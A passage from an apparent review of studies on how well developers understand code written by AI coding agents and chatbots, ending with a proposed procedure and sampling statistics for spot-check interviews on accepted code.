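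Purpose questions come closer to what a reviewer needs, and the coding-agent group also scored much lower on these. But one of the three was about how a CSS rule selects the parts of the page it applies to, which is general knowledge about CSS. Students in the chatbot group were more likely to have learned this, since they wrote their own CSS and about 43 percent of their requests were for help with syntax. The gap in purpose scores may therefore partly reflect what students learned about the languages.

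The two groups scored almost the same on questions about predicting the effect of a change, the most relevant skill for code review. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents still understand how their website behaves. The first explanation doesn't fit the scores well, because both groups got a quarter of the answers wrong, and the chatbot group did better on every other type of question. A simpler explanation is that each question included the relevant snippet, so a student who knew the language could work out the answer from it. If so, agent users can still reason about a few lines that someone picks out for them. Reviewing a whole change also requires finding the lines that matter, which these questions did not test.

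The result is also imprecise because there were only three such questions per student. The published errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about 18 points to a gain of nearly as much.

### Extending the game without the agent

Students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their own game: a win for occupying all four corners, different colours for the two players' symbols, and a reset button. Everyone could use only the restricted chatbot, and the agent group first got five minutes to practise with it. Afterwards, only 16 percent of the students said they had expected to have to change their code again.

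An extension task, such as adding the reset button, can reveal gaps in understanding that an interview might miss. Because each player places two symbols per turn, the program must track whether the current player has already placed one. A student who doesn't know that her code does this may clear the board without resetting the count. If someone presses reset after Player A's first symbol, Player A then gets only one symbol in the opening turn of the new game.

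The agent group met 3.8 percentage points more of the requirements than the chatbot group. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 16 points fewer to 24 points more, so the experiment doesn't show which group was better at extending its code. Balepur and colleagues used linked regressions, known as a path model, to break this small difference into three parts:

- **Better starting code, +17.7 points.** The agent group began with more complete games, and students with more complete games did better on the extension.
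- **Lower comprehension, −20.4 points.** The agent group scored lower on the 12 questions, and students with lower scores did worse on the extension.
- **Everything else, +6.5 points.** This remainder could easily be due to chance.

Together these put the agent group 3.8 points ahead in the raw comparison. Adjusting for the accuracy of the first game removes the first part, because it compares students who started from equally good code. The agent group then comes out roughly 14 points behind the chatbot group.

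Better starting code helps partly because of how the researchers scored the extension. Six of the 12 requirements count as failed if players can't place symbols or the game can't detect a win. A student whose first game lacked either function had to build it before the new features could earn any points.

The adjusted comparison probably makes the agent look worse than it is. Suppose Ana used the agent, Ben used the chatbot, and their first games are equally good. Ben is probably a strong programmer, because he wrote his game almost unaided in 50 minutes. Ana's game is much weaker evidence of her skill, because in the agent group, students with low scores on the background quiz submitted games about as good as those of high scorers. If Ben then does better on the extension, the reason may be his general skill rather than his knowledge of this particular game. Balepur and colleagues adjusted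 for the quiz scores, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't fully measure programming skill.

The estimated effect of low comprehension has the same weakness, since good programmers tend to answer more questions correctly and also write better extensions. Poor understanding plausibly made the games harder to extend, but 20 points is probably too high. Random assignment removes this bias only from the raw comparison between the two tools, which is also the comparison that matters to someone choosing a tool for a small project. In that comparison, better code and poorer understanding roughly cancelled out.

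An extension task tests understanding best when everyone starts from the same code. Otherwise, a developer may pass because an agent wrote her a tidy program in which the right place for a reset button is obvious, or fail because her program was already broken. Borg and colleagues could have added a third phase comparing each developer with a newcomer to the same game, which would have helped to separate the developer's understanding from the quality of the code.

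### Pasted prompts and automatic acceptance

Balepur and colleagues looked for habits associated with low comprehension in the agent group. They sorted the group's 152 prompts into four kinds and found that about 79 percent copied a requirement from the task description. The nine students who at least once put a requirement into technical terms, for instance by naming the HTML tag that should hold the status message, averaged 74 percent on the comprehension questions, compared with 65 percent for students who copied requirements.

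The paper states that students who copied requirements had the lowest comprehension, but its table gives a slightly lower average, 63.5 percent, for the six who asked the agent to explain the code. The average for those who copied is close to the average for all agent users, because 25 of the 27 copied at least one requirement. A further analysis, based on the share of each kind of prompt and adjusted for background knowledge, linked copying to lower comprehension than technical prompts, and asking for explanations to the lowest comprehension of all. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, by contrast, people who asked for explanations did well. Six students are too few to establish whether asking for explanations lowers comprehension, and some may have asked because they were already confused.

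Students could also accept code without deciding to. If they sent a new prompt while the agent's last edits were awaiting approval, the tool accepted those edits automatically. In a tool like this, Dana would accept `late_fee` by asking for the next feature, and a log would record an acceptance even if she had never looked at the function.

| How students handled edits | Students | Average comprehension | Average background score |
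|---|---|---|---|
| Let the tool accept them automatically | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Rejected them or changed them by hand | 15 | 66% | 68% |
| Accepted all files with one click | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 78% | 71% |

Students appear in more than one row if they did more than one of these things. Students who accepted files one at a time understood more than those who let edits through automatically, but they also knew more about web programming beforehand. The difference remained after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this prior knowledge, though they give no margin of error for it.

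As in Shen and Tamkin's trial, participants chose their own habits, so the figures show only a correlation. Automatic acceptance was also rare, making up about 5 percent of all recorded responses to edits. If the six students handled edits about as often as everyone else, it made up only about a quarter of their responses, which seems too little to explain their low scores. It may be more useful as a sign that a user has stopped paying attention. Researchers could test whether it does harm in itself by switching it off for a random half of users.

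Even the students who accepted each file separately scored below the chatbot group's average of 84 percent. They could have clicked on each file without reading it, so this is weak evidence about how well careful reading can make up for not having written the code.

### Why students still wanted the agent

Right after submitting their games, students rated how well they understood their code. The agent group gave lower ratings than the chatbot group. Across both groups, the ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in comprehension scores, so students who understood less tended to be aware of it. Students still preferred the agent, including those in the chatbot group, who never used it in the experiment. The chatbot group rated their preference for working with an agent on future tasks at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot and 4.1 for being able to switch between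 the two.

Students mainly liked the speed and ease. "I didn't have to think at all," one wrote. Some felt no need to review the agent's changes because they could see the game working in the preview. Another rarely reviewed them, even though they believed this would be "detrimental in the long run".

These preferences are reasonable, since the students took part for course credit, expected no questions about the code, and had no use for the game afterwards. The chatbot was also unusually frustrating. One student called it "totally useless", and five tried to talk it out of its restrictions. The ratings show that students would not choose this chatbot just to understand their code, which is a problem for anyone designing assistants that make users do more of the thinking. A developer who had to maintain the code for a year might choose differently.

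### How much agent-written code people read

Balepur and colleagues recorded how students accepted edits but not how much of the code they read. Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, asked students how much they had read in a university course on building software with agents. Eighteen pairs of students had one week to build and publish an application of at least 100,000 lines, and 33 of the 36 students answered a survey afterwards. The median respondent reported reading 30 percent of the generated code before committing it, and 45 percent of respondents reported reading at most a fifth.

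The students could hardly have read all the code. The median application had 11,115 lines, and the median student spent 8 hours on the assignment. A student who did nothing but read would have had to cover nearly 1,400 lines an hour, or about 700 if the pair had split the work. Several students blamed the size target and the deadline for their lack of review, so the figures for review may be lower than in ordinary work. But the survey came from their own instructor, which gave them a reason to exaggerate how much they had read. Their estimates of how much code they had written themselves were unrelated to the amounts declared in their commits.

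In the same survey, 55 percent said they could not modify the code without the agent. Pinto and colleagues also write that 58 percent "could not explain any part of the code to a colleague", but these students had disagreed with a statement about being able to explain it. Their disagreement most naturally means that they could not explain every part of the code, rather than that they could explain none of it.

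Students who had read more of the code also rated their knowledge of it higher, but the correlation was modest (0.35). Confidence in their own programming correlated more strongly with self-rated knowledge (0.60), so skill may again explain why some students both read more and knew more. One student said of the generated code, "if it was working, I simply accepted it, without analyzing the code itself".

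Screen recordings avoid the problem of self-reports. In *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues recorded the screens of 11 students in two 20-minute sessions each, while an EEG headset measured the electrical activity of their brains. Students used Copilot Chat, which proposed changes for them to apply, in one session and the Cursor agent, which edited files directly, in the other. They worked on their own project in one session and on an unfamiliar application in the other.

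The researchers divided each session into cycles, each running from one prompt to the next, and noted what students looked at during each cycle. The table shows the share of cycles in which students read code.

| Project | Agent | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own | 29% | 73% |
| Unfamiliar application | 34% | 62% |

Agent users mostly checked the result by running the application, doing so in 83 percent of cycles, compared with 47 percent for chat assistant users. This works for faults that show up on the screen. But a borrower's page showing a 2-dollar fee looks fine to someone who doesn't remember that the fee should be 50 cents, and someone who tests only the third and tenth days will miss a fault that appears only on the fourth.

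The 29 percent needs some care because Schutz and colleagues counted reading a diff, the display of changed lines, as reading the AI's output and not as reading code. An agent user who checked every changed line in the diff without opening the file would count as not having read the code. Still, the most common pattern with the agent, in 28 percent of cycles, was to go straight from the prompt to the running application without looking at the AI's output or the code. The chat assistant's figures may also be high because students had to open their files to apply its suggestions, whether or not they checked the code.

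The 29 and 73 percent figures also come from different students, because five used the agent on their own project and the other six used the chat assistant on theirs. When the researchers compared each student's two sessions, the drop in code reading with the agent was statistically significant (p = 0.006), so the direction of the result is fairly secure even with 11 students. The study did not test comprehension, so we don't know how much the drop affected the students' understanding.

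The brain recordings suggested that working with the agent was more mentally demanding, although the readings for agent use on students' own projects come from only three people. In another experiment, with 24 developers working on existing code, *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) found that Copilot's agent mode cut the workload developers reported by 57.4 percent and the time they needed by 61.7 percent compared with its question-and-answer mode. It did not significantly improve the correctness of the code. The recordings in this experiment, too, showed developers moving from active collaboration to passive supervision.

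## Finding planted errors in one's own, generated and unfamiliar code

Reviewers have to find faulty lines by themselves, which the quizzes did not test. Oertel and colleagues planted errors in short pieces of Java code and had 35 people search for them. Each participant searched three pieces: one they had written alone, one they had produced with a chat model, and one they had never seen. On average, they found 88.5 percent of the errors in their own code, 80 percent in the generated code and 66.9 percent in the unfamiliar code.

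### One method per task

The participants were students, doctoral candidates, academic staff and professional developers with at least basic Java skills. Each of the three tasks was to write one method, Java's term for a function. One method removes the line break at the end of a text, another converts percentages to grades, and the last computes an invoice from customer type and order size. Each participant wrote one method without AI, produced another with the chat model, and only read the description of the remaining one. The researchers varied which task went with which condition.

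Participants read each task description before they learned whether they could use the model, or whether they had to solve the task at all. Otherwise, people who expected the model to do the work might have read less carefully. The precaution was less effective for the third task, because participants could work out which condition was left.

When a participant submitted a method, the experimenter ran a set of hidden tests. If one failed, the participant saw an example of the wrong result and revised the code. Both of the participant's methods therefore passed the same tests before the experimenter planted any errors.

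After a short interview, the experimenter put four mutations into each of these two methods. The unfamiliar method, which the researchers had prepared beforehand, contained five, so that participants could not rely on a fixed number. They saw the task description, an example of the method in use and the altered code, and had to find the errors without AI or other outside help.

### Why participants did not expect the search

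At the start, the researchers told participants they were studying how generative AI affects code quality and efficiency, and how people work with such tools. They did not mention comprehension or the search for errors. Participants who knew about the search might have studied the model's code far more closely than usual, which could have hidden the difference the experiment was meant to measure.

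Oertel and colleagues support this precaution by citing a memory experiment from *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021). Participants copied arrangements of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another, with only one window visible at a time. They could memorise several pictures at once or look back more often to save effort. Those who looked back more remembered less in a later test. But when the researchers forced participants to rely on looking back as much as possible, those who knew about the test almost completely made up for the loss.

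A warning does not always have this effect. In another of these experiments, participants could choose how often to look back, and looking back still harmed their memory even though they knew about the test. It is therefore hard to say how a warning would have affected the programmers. The results from Rostock apply to developers who don't expect to be tested on their code, and those who do might do better.

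### One mutation and two ways to find it

Suppose Dana wrote this method for the line-break task:

```java
static String chomp(String s) {
    if (s.endsWith("\r\n")) {
        return s.substring(0, s.length() - 2);
    }
    if (s.endsWith("\n")) {
        return s.substring(0, s.length() - 1);
    }
    return s;
}
```

Windows traditionally marks a line break with two characters, `\r\n`, and most other systems use only `\n`. The method first checks whether the text ends in `\r\n` and, if so, removes both characters. If the text ends in only `\n`, it removes that one character. It returns text without a final line break unchanged.

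One kind of mutation in the experiment adds or subtracts one from a number. Here it could change the second `return` line:

```java
        return s.substring(0, s.length() - 2);
```

The code still compiles, but `"book\n"` now becomes `"boo"`. A text containing only `\n` crashes the program, because the number of characters to keep comes out as -1. Apache Commons, the library the researchers took this task from, once had a similar fault. According to a bug report, its *StringUtils.chopNewLine* method failed on a lone `\n` because it looked for a preceding character that did not exist.

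Dana can find the mutation by reasoning that a one-character line break requires removing one character. She can also find it by remembering that she typed a 1 there, without thinking about what the number does.

Other mutations reversed a condition, swapped a plus for a minus or replaced one type of customer with another. The researchers avoided changes that the compiler would reject, because they wanted to test people's understanding of the code's logic rather than their knowledge of Java's rules.

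### Detection, false alarms and speed

| | Own code | Generated code | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| False alarms, as a share of all marked places | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Average time until submission | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per mutation found, simple average | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| Seconds per mutation found, model estimate | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

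In unfamiliar code, participants missed more mutations and more often marked correct code as faulty. Of the 134 places they marked, 17 were correct, compared with 3 of 127 in their own code and 4 of 116 in generated code.

The seconds per mutation are the time a participant spent on a method divided by the number of mutations found. The estimates in the last row come from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, its position in the session and the participant's experience and skill. They are lower than the simple averages mainly because the model gives less weight to a few very slow searches.

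According to these estimates, participants needed 1.28 times as long per mutation in generated code as in their own. In unfamiliar code, they needed 2.1 times as long as in generated code and 2.68 times as long as in their own. In one sentence, the paper mistakenly reports that participants took "268% longer" in their own code than in unfamiliar code, when they took 168% longer in unfamiliar code.

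Participants were clearly faster in generated code than in unfamiliar code, needing about 52 percent less time per mutation (95 percent confidence interval roughly 40 to 62 percent). It is much less certain that they were faster in their own code than in generated code. They needed about 22 percent less time in their own code, but the interval runs from 1 to 38 percent (p = 0.043). They found 124 of 140 mutations in their own code and 112 of 140 in generated code, a difference of about one mutation for every three people. The researchers did not test this difference in detection separately from speed.

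Measuring seconds per mutation can also make people who give up early look faster. If Ana finds two of four mutations in a minute and stops, she averages 30 seconds per mutation. If Ben finds all four in 140 seconds, he averages 35 and looks slower. In this experiment, the detection rates put the three conditions in the same order as the times, so the order does not depend on this flaw in the measure.

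Oertel and colleagues conclude from the comparison with unfamiliar code that prompting a model, judging its output and fitting it into a program builds at least a partial understanding of the code. They may be right, but participants had also spent nearly 15 minutes on the task. They had run the code, seen what went wrong and learned what a correct result looks like. For the unfamiliar method, they had only read a description. To separate knowledge of the code from knowledge of the task, researchers could have people solve a task and then look for planted errors in someone else's solution to it.

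### How much of the advantage was memory?

After the search, the experimenter went through the marked places and asked participants whether they had remembered the original code or had to think. They attributed 59.3 percent of their finds in their own code to memory, and 34.3 percent of those in generated code. Applying these percentages to the totals gives a rough breakdown:

| | Own code | Generated code |
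|---|---|---|
| Found by remembering | 74 | 38 |
| Found by thinking | 50 | 74 |
| Missed | 16 | 28 |

Participants found 50 of the 66 mutations that they did not recognise from memory in their own code (76 percent), and 74 of the 102 that they did not recognise in generated code (73 percent). If they had recognised 74 mutations from memory in the generated code too, and had found the rest at the same 73 percent, they would have found about 122 instead of 112. Memory could therefore account for most of their higher detection rate in their own code. The paper gives no separate times for remembered mutations, so a similar calculation for speed isn't possible.

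The breakdown relies on participants' accounts of how they found each error, which may be wrong. The remembered mutations may also have been the easy ones. If so, the mutations left over in participants' own code were harder than those left over in generated code, and finding them at about the same rate would reflect a better understanding of that code.

Memory and understanding are also hard to separate, because someone who has worked out why the number must be 1 is more likely to remember it. Five participants said they later knew where to look because of mistakes they had made while programming, which fits Shen and Tamkin's view that people learn from encountering errors. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured recall, but argue that both recall and comprehension contribute to cognitive debt.

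That is a fair answer for a developer who returns to her code the same afternoon, but she will remember less of it after a few months. To estimate how quickly people forget code, Krüger et al. (2018) asked 60 open-source developers how familiar they still were with particular files. Familiarity depended especially on how often a developer had edited the file and how much of it she had written. A developer who mostly accepts suggestions may therefore have less to remember. The Rostock experiment took place in a single session, so it couldn't measure how the gap changes over time.

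### Self-ratings and performance

After programming and before searching for the mutations, participants rated how well they understood each of their two solutions, from 1 to 5. Of the 33 people with usable interviews, 18 gave both solutions the same rating, 12 rated their own code higher, and 3 rated the generated code higher. Each additional point was associated with about 20 percent less time per mutation (p = 0.041), after adjusting for experience and self-rated programming skill.

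These results are compatible because so many ratings were at the top of the scale. Twenty-four people gave their own code a 5, and 17 gave the generated code a 5. Anyone who rated both 5 could not show a small difference between them. The statistical model also compares people with each other, so it can detect that those with low ratings tended to be slow even if most people rated their two solutions equally. A team could reasonably take a low rating as a warning, but a 5 is weak evidence that a developer knows generated code as well as her own. Participants also gave their ratings without having to explain the code step by step, so the illusion of explanatory depth may have raised some ratings.

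Oertel and colleagues treat the agreement between ratings and performance as a sign that searching for mutations measures comprehension. Balepur and colleagues make the same argument for their quiz. But the two measures could agree for another reason, such as memory. If people who remember their code well both feel that they understand it and spot changes quickly, the ratings and the search results would agree even if understanding played a small part.

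In the final interview, all participants said that they generally understand generated code less well than code they write themselves. This is weaker evidence than the earlier ratings because the researchers had just revealed what the study was about. Nine people said that generated code feels more like unfamiliar code, although the group's search times for generated code were much closer to those for their own code. One participant said that human-written code was easier to understand and gave the unfamiliar method as an example, although an AI model had written it.

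### "Tests pass, zap, done"

Ten participants admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially. One recalled thinking, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

The screen recordings show no obvious difference in how people checked their two solutions. Twenty-five participants ran the supplied tests on their own code and 27 on the generated code. Programming took an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds with the model and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it, but participants did not use the time they saved to examine the generated code more closely.

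Finding errors took only half a minute longer in generated code, so participants still saved a lot of time overall. Oertel and colleagues describe the cognitive debt in this setting as small and promptly repaid. They add that code quality may also suffer, since participants missed 28 mutations in generated code and 16 in their own. Whether saving ten minutes is worth one more missed error for every three people depends on what the code does.

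Participants who kept more of the model's lines took longer per mutation, as did those who copied more of the task description into their prompts. Those who did both were even slower. The students who pasted requirements into a coding agent showed a similar pattern, and the same doubt about cause and effect applies here. The Rostock researchers also had not planned this analysis.

### Is finding errors a good test of comprehension?

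Researchers disagree about what a comprehension test should measure. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, observed that the field had never defined comprehension, so in practice it meant whatever the experimental task measured. Of the 95 experiments surveyed in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022), 33 had participants answer questions about code, 26 had them determine a program's output and only 11 had them debug code.

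A search for mutations is easier to score than free-text answers, and it works with any correct solution, regardless of how it was written. It is also closer to why people read code at work. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, points out that people usually need to understand code in order to do something else, such as fix a bug or add a feature.

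*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for measuring how long people take. Five experienced engineers ranked eight Java methods by how hard they were to understand, and the researchers checked which measurements from 44 students produced a similar ranking. The time students needed to predict a method's output did best, with a correlation of 0.86, which means the two rankings put roughly 93 percent of pairs of methods in the same order. Students' difficulty ratings reached only 0.50 to 0.64, and questions about the code's surface structure were useless. But the study left out debugging tasks, and it measured how difficult code is, not how well a particular person understands it. The results make timing a plausible measure, but they don't show that seconds per mutation is a good one.

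A search for errors also requires more than comprehension. *A Facet-Based Perspective on Code Comprehension Task Design for Empirical Research* (Bartl, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a test of critical evaluation as well as of analysing code and grasping its overall design. Someone may understand what a method does and still not notice that it should do something else. When Bartl and colleagues tried out 12 comprehension tasks of their own on 34 people, 10 needed revision, and many had not tested what they were designed to test. Participants often concentrated on single lines when the researchers wanted them to consider the code as a whole. Mutations may have the same weakness, since each is a small change in one place.

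Searching for planted errors tests both comprehension and evaluation, which is an advantage for code review. A team that relies on Dana's approval of `late_fee` needs her to understand the function and to notice if it charges the wrong amount. A poor result, however, won't show which ability she lacked.

### When the remembered version is wrong

In the experiment, the version that participants remembered had passed the hidden tests, so anything that looked different from it was probably an error. Real reviewers often have no correct version to remember. Suppose the AI tool had written `late_fee` with `<` in place of `<=` from the start, and Dana accepted it. Weeks later she would remember the `<`, so the faulty line would look right to her. She could find the error only by reasoning from the library's rule.

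Remembering the correct version can help a developer when somebody later changes code she knows well. But review tools normally show the old lines beside the new ones, so she does not have to remember them. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much an author's memory would help her in a review, and it provides little evidence about faults that were already in the code when she accepted it.

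Developers reviewing a colleague's change are more like the participants given the unfamiliar method, who found 66.9 percent of the mutations. But those participants knew the code contained errors, had a written description to compare it with, and had to read only one method. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many defects people catch in ordinary review, where they may be reading hundreds of correct lines.

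The gap between written and generated code could be larger in ordinary work. Three participants saw little or no difference in their understanding of such small methods but expected one with larger tasks. The chat model was also a modest one, the openly available Qwen3-32B, which the researchers ran on their own hardware to protect participants' data, with step-by-step reasoning switched off for speed. When they gave it only the description of the grade task, it failed on the first attempt in all ten trials. Participants who got such an answer had to find out what was wrong, which probably taught them something about the code. A stronger model would have spared them that work, though Oertel and colleagues note that its code might also have been closer to what people expected and so easier to understand.

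## How to run spot-check interviews on accepted code

Oertel and colleagues could measure how many errors people found because they had planted the errors. Few teams will do this in their own product, but any team can pick a change that a developer accepted this week and ask her about it. Most of the evidence on how to ask comes from programming courses, where teachers examined students on programs the students had written, before AI could write them.

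### Students who could not explain working programs

*Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, 2021) tried such questions in an online JavaScript course for working adults in Finland. In one exercise, students wrote a function that joins a musical note's name to its pitch ("G" and 4 become "G4"), submitted it, and then answered three questions about it in their own words. Of the 72 students whose function passed the automated tests, 27 got at least one question wrong. In a later exercise on loops, 20 of 66 did. The course ran in autumn 2020, so AI assistants can't explain these failures.

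The kind of question made a large difference to how many students could answer. Nearly all the students with a working function could name its two parameters, but about a quarter could not say where the parameters' values came from when they tried the function on a test page. Their teachers had supplied that page, so some of these students may still have understood their own function.

Others may have understood more than they managed to write down. One student wrote that a printed value "can't be accessed", which is literally false, but perhaps the student meant that the rest of the program can't use it. Many students were writing in a second language. Lehtinen and colleagues often could not tell poor expression from poor understanding, but an interviewer can ask what the person means.

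The answers predicted later results to some extent. Students who answered everything correctly in the first exercise earned a median of 98 percent of the points in the next four chapters, compared with 50 percent for those who passed the tests but got a question wrong. After the loops exercise, the medians were 86 and 71 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The questions about loops were vaguer ("Describe the responsibilities of your outer loop"), which may be why they separated students less well.

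A course or two of experience doesn't seem to ensure that people understand their own code. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) cites research in which students starting their second programming course failed simple questions about their own code about as often as complete beginners. Comparing people is difficult because each person answers questions about different code. *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (2023) cites earlier research which found that the same question could be much harder for one program than for another. A team should therefore be wary of ranking developers by their interview results.

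Good code doesn't show that the person who submitted it can explain it either. In the operating systems course where Sarne and colleagues had a language model examine students, scores for explaining the code were unrelated to scores for its quality (a correlation of −0.07). One student whose files showed strong signs of AI authorship explained a six-stage chain of commands step by step and scored 92. Another could not explain a `break` statement, which ends a loop, and insisted that the loop in their own script kept running. Explanation scores correlated with students' average grades (0.42), which suggests that such an examination partly measures general ability. Language models gave both kinds of score, and nobody has yet compared those scores with human examiners' judgements.

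### Guessing from the purpose

*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether beginners understand AI-written code. The 32 participants had completed one introductory Python course. For each of their five tasks, they first read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. They then read an AI-written version and predicted what it would actually return.

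Participants got all three predictions right in 59 percent of tasks when they worked from the description, but in only 32.5 percent when they worked from the code. Half of the functions were faulty, and participants did much worse on those. One function was supposed to reverse every word in a list and then sort the list, but a faulty version reversed each word again after sorting. Given "cat" and "dog", a correct function returns "god" and "tac", while the faulty one returns "dog" and "cat".

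Twenty-nine of the 32 participants at least once gave the same answer for the code as for the description, even though the code did something else. Zi and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, because they had warned participants that the code might contain bugs. Some participants may instead have been unable to read the code and used the description to guess. More than half said they had come across Python features they didn't know.

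Professional developers would presumably score much higher than 32.5 percent, but how these students went wrong is relevant to interviews with any developer. If a developer can work out the answer from what the code is supposed to do, the question doesn't test whether she has read the code.

### A procedure for a team

The steps below combine these findings with precautions from the earlier experiments. No study has tested the whole procedure in a company.

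1. **Draw changes at random after developers have accepted them.** A script can pick one from the previous day's list. The list should include some code that people wrote without AI, for comparison.
2. **Give risky changes a higher chance.** Changes to payments, logins or the deletion of data deserve more interviews than changes to the colour of a button. The team has to record the chance it gave each kind of change, or it can't calculate an overall rate later.
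3. **Interview the developer within a day or two.** Ten minutes should be enough for a small change. For a large one, the interviewer can pick a function at random and ask mainly about that.
4. **Show the code without the AI's explanation.** The interviewer removes comments and keeps the chat and the pull request's description out of sight. Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, recommends removing comments before physics students defend AI-assisted programs orally, though he has not yet tested this in a controlled study.
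5. **Ask five questions.** They cover the code's purpose, its result for a particular input, the effect of a change, a rejected alternative, and what would have led the developer to reject the code.
6. **Grade the answers against a key.** Somebody writes the key before the interview and runs the code to check the second and third answers. Two people then grade the notes or recording separately, and discuss disagreements only after both have finished.

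### One interview about ten lines

Suppose that a library lets borrowers renew a book twice, unless somebody else has reserved it. A renewal adds 14 days to the due date, or to today's date if the book is already overdue. Dana has accepted this function from a coding agent:

```python
def renew(loan, today, holds):
    if loan.renewals >= 2:
        return False
    if loan.book_id in holds:
        return False
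    start = max(loan.due, today)
    loan.due = start + timedelta(days=14)
    loan.renewals += 1
    save(loan)
    return True
```

The table shows how she might answer if she understands the function and if she doesn't.

| Question | Passing answer | Failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the function for? | It gives a borrower 14 more days, at most twice, unless somebody has reserved the book. | It renews a loan if the rules allow it. |
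| A book is due on 10 March. The borrower has renewed it once, nobody has reserved it, and she renews it on 7 March. What happens? | The function returns `True`. The book is now due on 24 March and has two renewals. | The function returns `True`, and the book is due on 21 March. |
| What if the sixth line became `start = loan.due`? | Nothing changes for books renewed on time. But a book due on 10 March and renewed on 30 March would get 24 March as its new date, so it would still be overdue. | It would do the same with less code. |
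| What else could the code have done, and why is this better? | It could always count from today, but people who renew early would lose days. | It could use an `if` instead of `max`, but `max` is neater. |
| What would have made you reject it? | If `holds` included cancelled reservations, nobody could renew those books. I checked how the program builds that list. | If the tests had failed. |

Dana's failing answer about the purpose is true, but she could have got it from the function's name. Her answer of 21 March is a sensible guess about how libraries work but wrong for this code, the kind of mistake that Zi and colleagues saw. The question reveals the mistake because the borrower renews early. If the borrower renewed on the due date, 10 March, counting from either the renewal date or the due date would give 24 March, and Dana could have guessed the right answer without understanding the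 code.

When asked what would have made them reject the code, a developer might answer, "If the tests had failed." That may be how they review code, but they could say it about any change. A sound answer describes a fault that this particular function could have. When the question is about alternatives, a good answer shows only that the developer can justify the code now. They may have made up the reason on the spot, as people did in the choice-blindness experiments.

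A reasonable rule is to pass Dana if her first three answers are right and at least one of the last two is sound. Small slips should not count against her. In the course run by Sarne and colleagues, forgetting a variable's name could not lower an answer's score below 4 out of 5. If Dana gets the date wrong, the interviewer can ask her to go through the lines aloud to find out whether she made an arithmetic mistake or misread the code.

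The time a developer takes to find the relevant code may also be informative. A teacher quoted in the workshop report *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) examined twenty students a month. Those who had done their own work found the relevant code within thirty seconds, while the others spent the full ten minutes searching on the first question. This is one teacher's impression, and anyone takes longer to find a line in a large change.

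### How many interviews are enough?

Suppose that developers don't understand 20 percent of the changes they accept. The chance that a randomly drawn change is one they do understand is then 0.8, and the chance that ten in a row are is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11 percent. So ten interviews will find at least one change that the developer doesn't understand with a probability of

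1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89

| Changes not understood | Chance of finding one in 10 interviews | Chance of finding one in 20 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

Ten interviews will therefore usually reveal a common problem and often miss a rarer one. After twenty interviews without a failure, a team can rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent at 95 percent confidence, because at a true rate of 14 percent it would still see no failures about 5 percent of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). To rule out rates above 5 percent, the team would need 59 interviews without a failure, and for 1 percent it would need 299.

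When some interviews fail, the estimate is just as rough. Four failures in twenty suggest a rate of 20 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 44 percent. A drop from four failures in one quarter to two in the next is therefore not good evidence that a team has improved.

If the team interviewed developers about a larger share of risky changes than ordinary ones, it has to correct for this when estimating the overall failure rate. Suppose developers accepted 200 changes in a month, 20 of them risky, and the team held ten interviews about each kind. Developers failed four of the interviews about risky changes and one of those about ordinary changes. The raw failure rate is 5 out of 20, or 25 percent, but it is too high because risky changes made up half of the interviews and only a tenth of the accepted changes. If the team had asked about every change, it could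 expect failures on about 8 of the 20 risky changes and 18 of the 180 ordinary ones, which is 26 out of 200, or 13 percent.

Missed interviews can distort the result. If a team draws twenty changes but holds only sixteen interviews, and no developer fails, the four missing developers may have been busy, or they may have been avoiding questions they couldn't answer. In the third exercise that Sarne and colleagues studied, 21 of the 237 students who submitted code had not taken the examination when the researchers collected their data. A team should report the number of missed interviews next to its failure rate.

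### Wrong grades

These calculations assume that graders make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they catch 75 percent of the developers who don't understand the code and wrongly fail 10 percent of those who do. If developers don't understand 20 out of 100 changes, graders would correctly fail 15 and wrongly fail 8. The observed failure rate of 23 percent would be close to the true rate of 20 percent, but about a third of the failures would be mistakes.

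The same graders do much worse when the problem is rare. If developers don't understand 5 of the 100 changes, the graders will fail about 4 correctly and between 9 and 10 by mistake. The team would see a rate of about 13 percent, more than twice the true one. If it knows roughly how often its graders are wrong, it can correct the overall rate:

true rate = (share failed − wrongful failure rate) / (share noticed − wrongful failure rate)

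For the first example, this gives (0.23 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10) = 0.20. The correction fixes the average but doesn't show which developers the graders failed by mistake.

Lenient grading also makes a run of passed interviews weaker evidence of understanding. If graders never fail anyone wrongly but catch only 75 percent of real failures, twenty passes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 19 percent, instead of 14.

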